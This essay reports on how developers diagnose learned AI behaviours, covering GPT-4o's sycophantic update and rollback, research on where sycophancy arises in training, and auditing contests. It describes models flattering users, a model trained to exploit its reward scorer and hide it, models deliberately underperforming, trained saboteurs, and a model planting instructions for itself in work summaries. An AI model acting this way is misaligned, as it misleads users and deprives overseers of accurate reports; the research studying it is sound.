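A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with another learned behaviour much faster. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous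 version, which took about 24 hours.

Detection therefore took three days, and the rollback was complete about two days later. A rollback was possible because the flattery had become much worse in one release and the release before it was still available. The goblins had built up over several releases, and reversing those releases would also have removed every other improvement since the autumn.

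OpenAI published its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The statement said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, but gave almost no other detail about the cause. Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good outage postmortem.

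In the longer account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the flattery in combination. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

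A newspaper investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a quicker and more definite diagnosis. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, it reports that teams gathered in a "war room" on the Monday, examined what had gone into the update and found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Both accounts could be true. The teams may have identified a likely main cause within a day, but four days later OpenAI was still not prepared to blame that change alone. If the changes did damage only in combination, it would have been difficult to single one out, since testing them individually had already given reassuring results.

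The rollback also left part of the problem in place because the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The April update therefore made an existing tendency worse, and the changes in that update could not fully explain it.

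People noticed the tendency before any monitor detected it. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Before the April release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version felt wrong. But users in a trial liked it and came back more often, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not check for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the warning, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

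### Two studies, two origins for sycophancy

More than a year after the GPT-4o incident, researchers still disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. A language model first learns to predict ordinary text (pre-training). Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally they usually train it on preferences between pairs of answers. Most researchers blame this last stage, as OpenAI did when it pointed to user feedback.

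In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, giving nine comparisons. After fine-tuning on examples, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

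Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They found that the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. On a similar test by Yang and colleagues, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

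The difference probably comes from the tests. Blank and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, then raised a short objection such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues asked maths and medical questions, then argued back in four increasingly forceful ways, the last of which included citations. A model that already gives way to strong arguments has less room to get worse. The disagreement shows that investigators who measure the same behaviour in two reasonable ways may blame different stages of training. Neither group studied GPT-4o, but OpenAI would have faced the same problem.

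Blank and colleagues could go further because OLMo 3 has only seven billion weights, which made it practical to retrain. Nearly half of its preference data came from two other models. The preferred answers came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

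This diagnosis is very convincing, and it implies that using two models that are about equally sycophantic would fix the problem. But the cause was a decision about how to produce the data, which nobody could have discovered by reading the data. Of about 260,000 examples, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed the model giving in. The preferred answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones.

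### Why these failures resist diagnosis

Bisection would have failed on this dataset. Suppose an engineer split it at random and trained one model on each half. Each half would contain about 62,500 of the answers written by the Qwen pair, and Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 were enough for the full effect. Both models would probably be sycophantic, so the engineer could not rule out either half. In the ticket seller's search, by contrast, exactly one half of the changes could contain the fault.

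Ranking the examples by their likely influence didn't work either. Blank and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after preference training, then looked for examples that would push it in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked examples barely reduced the sycophancy. Other researchers had earlier used the same method to remove 30,000 examples, which eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Some learned behaviours can therefore be traced largely to a particular set of examples, but an investigator can't know in advance whether a given behaviour can.

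The symptom is also harder to recognise than an outage because it is a change in how often something appears, and any single mention of a goblin is harmless, just as any single compliment may be deserved. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and its use rises by 175%. Even after the rise, a tester who reads 500 answers has only a 13% chance of seeing the word. OpenAI can count words across millions of answers, which makes the rise obvious, but someone first has to think of counting that word. The company was lucky that a researcher had come across a few goblins and asked about them.

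A learned behaviour can also outlast its source. Removing a discrete bug confirms the diagnosis because the fault stops. But OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and then saw more mentions of goblins in its next model. Someone who didn't know that training examples had been reused might have concluded that the personality was unrelated to the goblins.

The most decisive test is usually to retrain the model without the suspected cause, but this is expensive, so developers look for cheaper evidence. One option is data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data pushed a model towards a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal taught a small model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", partly by giving a bonus reward to some of the answers that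 contained "QZXBT". The methods then had to find the answers that had received the bonus.

At first they seemed to work, scoring more than four times better than chance. But a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by how much they changed the model did about as well. The methods had identified the steps where the model learned something, but not which answers had taught it the trigger. When Nautiyal tried to separate individual answers, the results varied between attempts. Five attempts with one leading method scored between 0.45 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

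The results of retraining were much clearer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving out the answers that had received the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while leaving out the same number of other answers made no difference. But a single retraining run could mislead, because three runs of the main experiment with identical settings produced the behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. A developer who retrained once and saw an improvement might only have been lucky. Repeating the test is cheap with a model of 1.5 billion weights, but very few companies could afford it with a large one.

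### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how often diagnosis fails by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. Real incidents don't allow this, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective, and three of them found it. The paper also mentions a similar contest in which some models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators who could see only what the models wrote could not identify which models were doing this.

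The contest is hard to repeat with people, since a team that knows the answer can't take part again. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to attempt it. The agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025. Its main weakness was that it settled too early on one hypothesis, as the Cloudflare engineers did when they suspected an attack. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

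That is less impressive than it sounds, because just four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include a correct answer 43% of the time. Either the agents often shared wrong ideas, or the system that pooled their findings missed some of the right ones.

The agent did best with tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. A developer can do both, but an outside researcher who can only talk to the model would probably find it much harder to explain a behaviour, even after noticing it first.

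Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flattered users or made up citations, and others were secretly loyal to a government. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator faced | Success rate |
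|---|---|
| All models, ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| All models, with the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| The hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

A developer would have to choose one of the ten guesses to act on, so these figures overstate how useful the investigator would be in practice. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and it could write only 25,000 tokens before it had to guess. A current model with more time would probably do considerably better.

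The agents often had the evidence but misread it. For example, one planted behaviour made a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. An auxiliary tool described this pattern accurately, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely from training, so the success rates could overstate how well agents would do on cases like GPT-4o.

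The task in these contests also differed slightly from OpenAI's. The auditors had to discover what was wrong with a model, whereas OpenAI already knew its models were talking about goblins and needed to find out why.

### Whether AI tools shorten the search

Some tools now detect planted behaviours reliably. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour in plain language. It detected all seven behaviours they had planted. An earlier tool of the same kind missed some of them and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The new tool only halved the rate of false reports, so investigators still have to check its answers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, in which auditors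 lightly train a model on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditors did not know what triggered them.

People working with AI agents have also done well on easier cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on five models. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

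Evidence about finding causes is scarcer. The most relevant comes from *No Second Run* (2026), which describes AI agents that traced strange outputs to the training data. During two pilot training runs, the agents noticed recurring oddities in a model's replies to greetings and common questions. They wrote programs to detect each pattern and ran them on all 1,053 subsets of the data. People decided which suspects to investigate first, and the agents then proposed corrections. In one case, files full of repetitive configuration text had got into the training data. The team corrected the data for all three problems the paper describes and tested the model again.

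The agents almost certainly saved time, because a search like this would take people very long. The search worked because the strange outputs resembled the data that had caused them. The goblin case was similar, since Codex could look for two particular words. The OLMo 3 data had no such resemblance to the outputs, so a faster search would have found nothing. An agent might suggest sooner that the choice of models was to blame, but someone would still have to retrain the model to check. Nobody has published how long such diagnoses take with and without AI tools.

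AI tools may speed up repair more than diagnosis. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to propose further training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. The agents worked from test scores, so a developer could use the same approach on a behaviour whose cause it had never found.

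In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy of reporting misbehaviour by its models soon after observing it, even if it has not "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour, according to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026). The first six reports covered incidents from the previous six months. One report concerned an unreleased model that had to summarise its work during long tasks so that it could continue later. In 27 cases during training, the summaries contained what amounted to instructions planted for its own later use.
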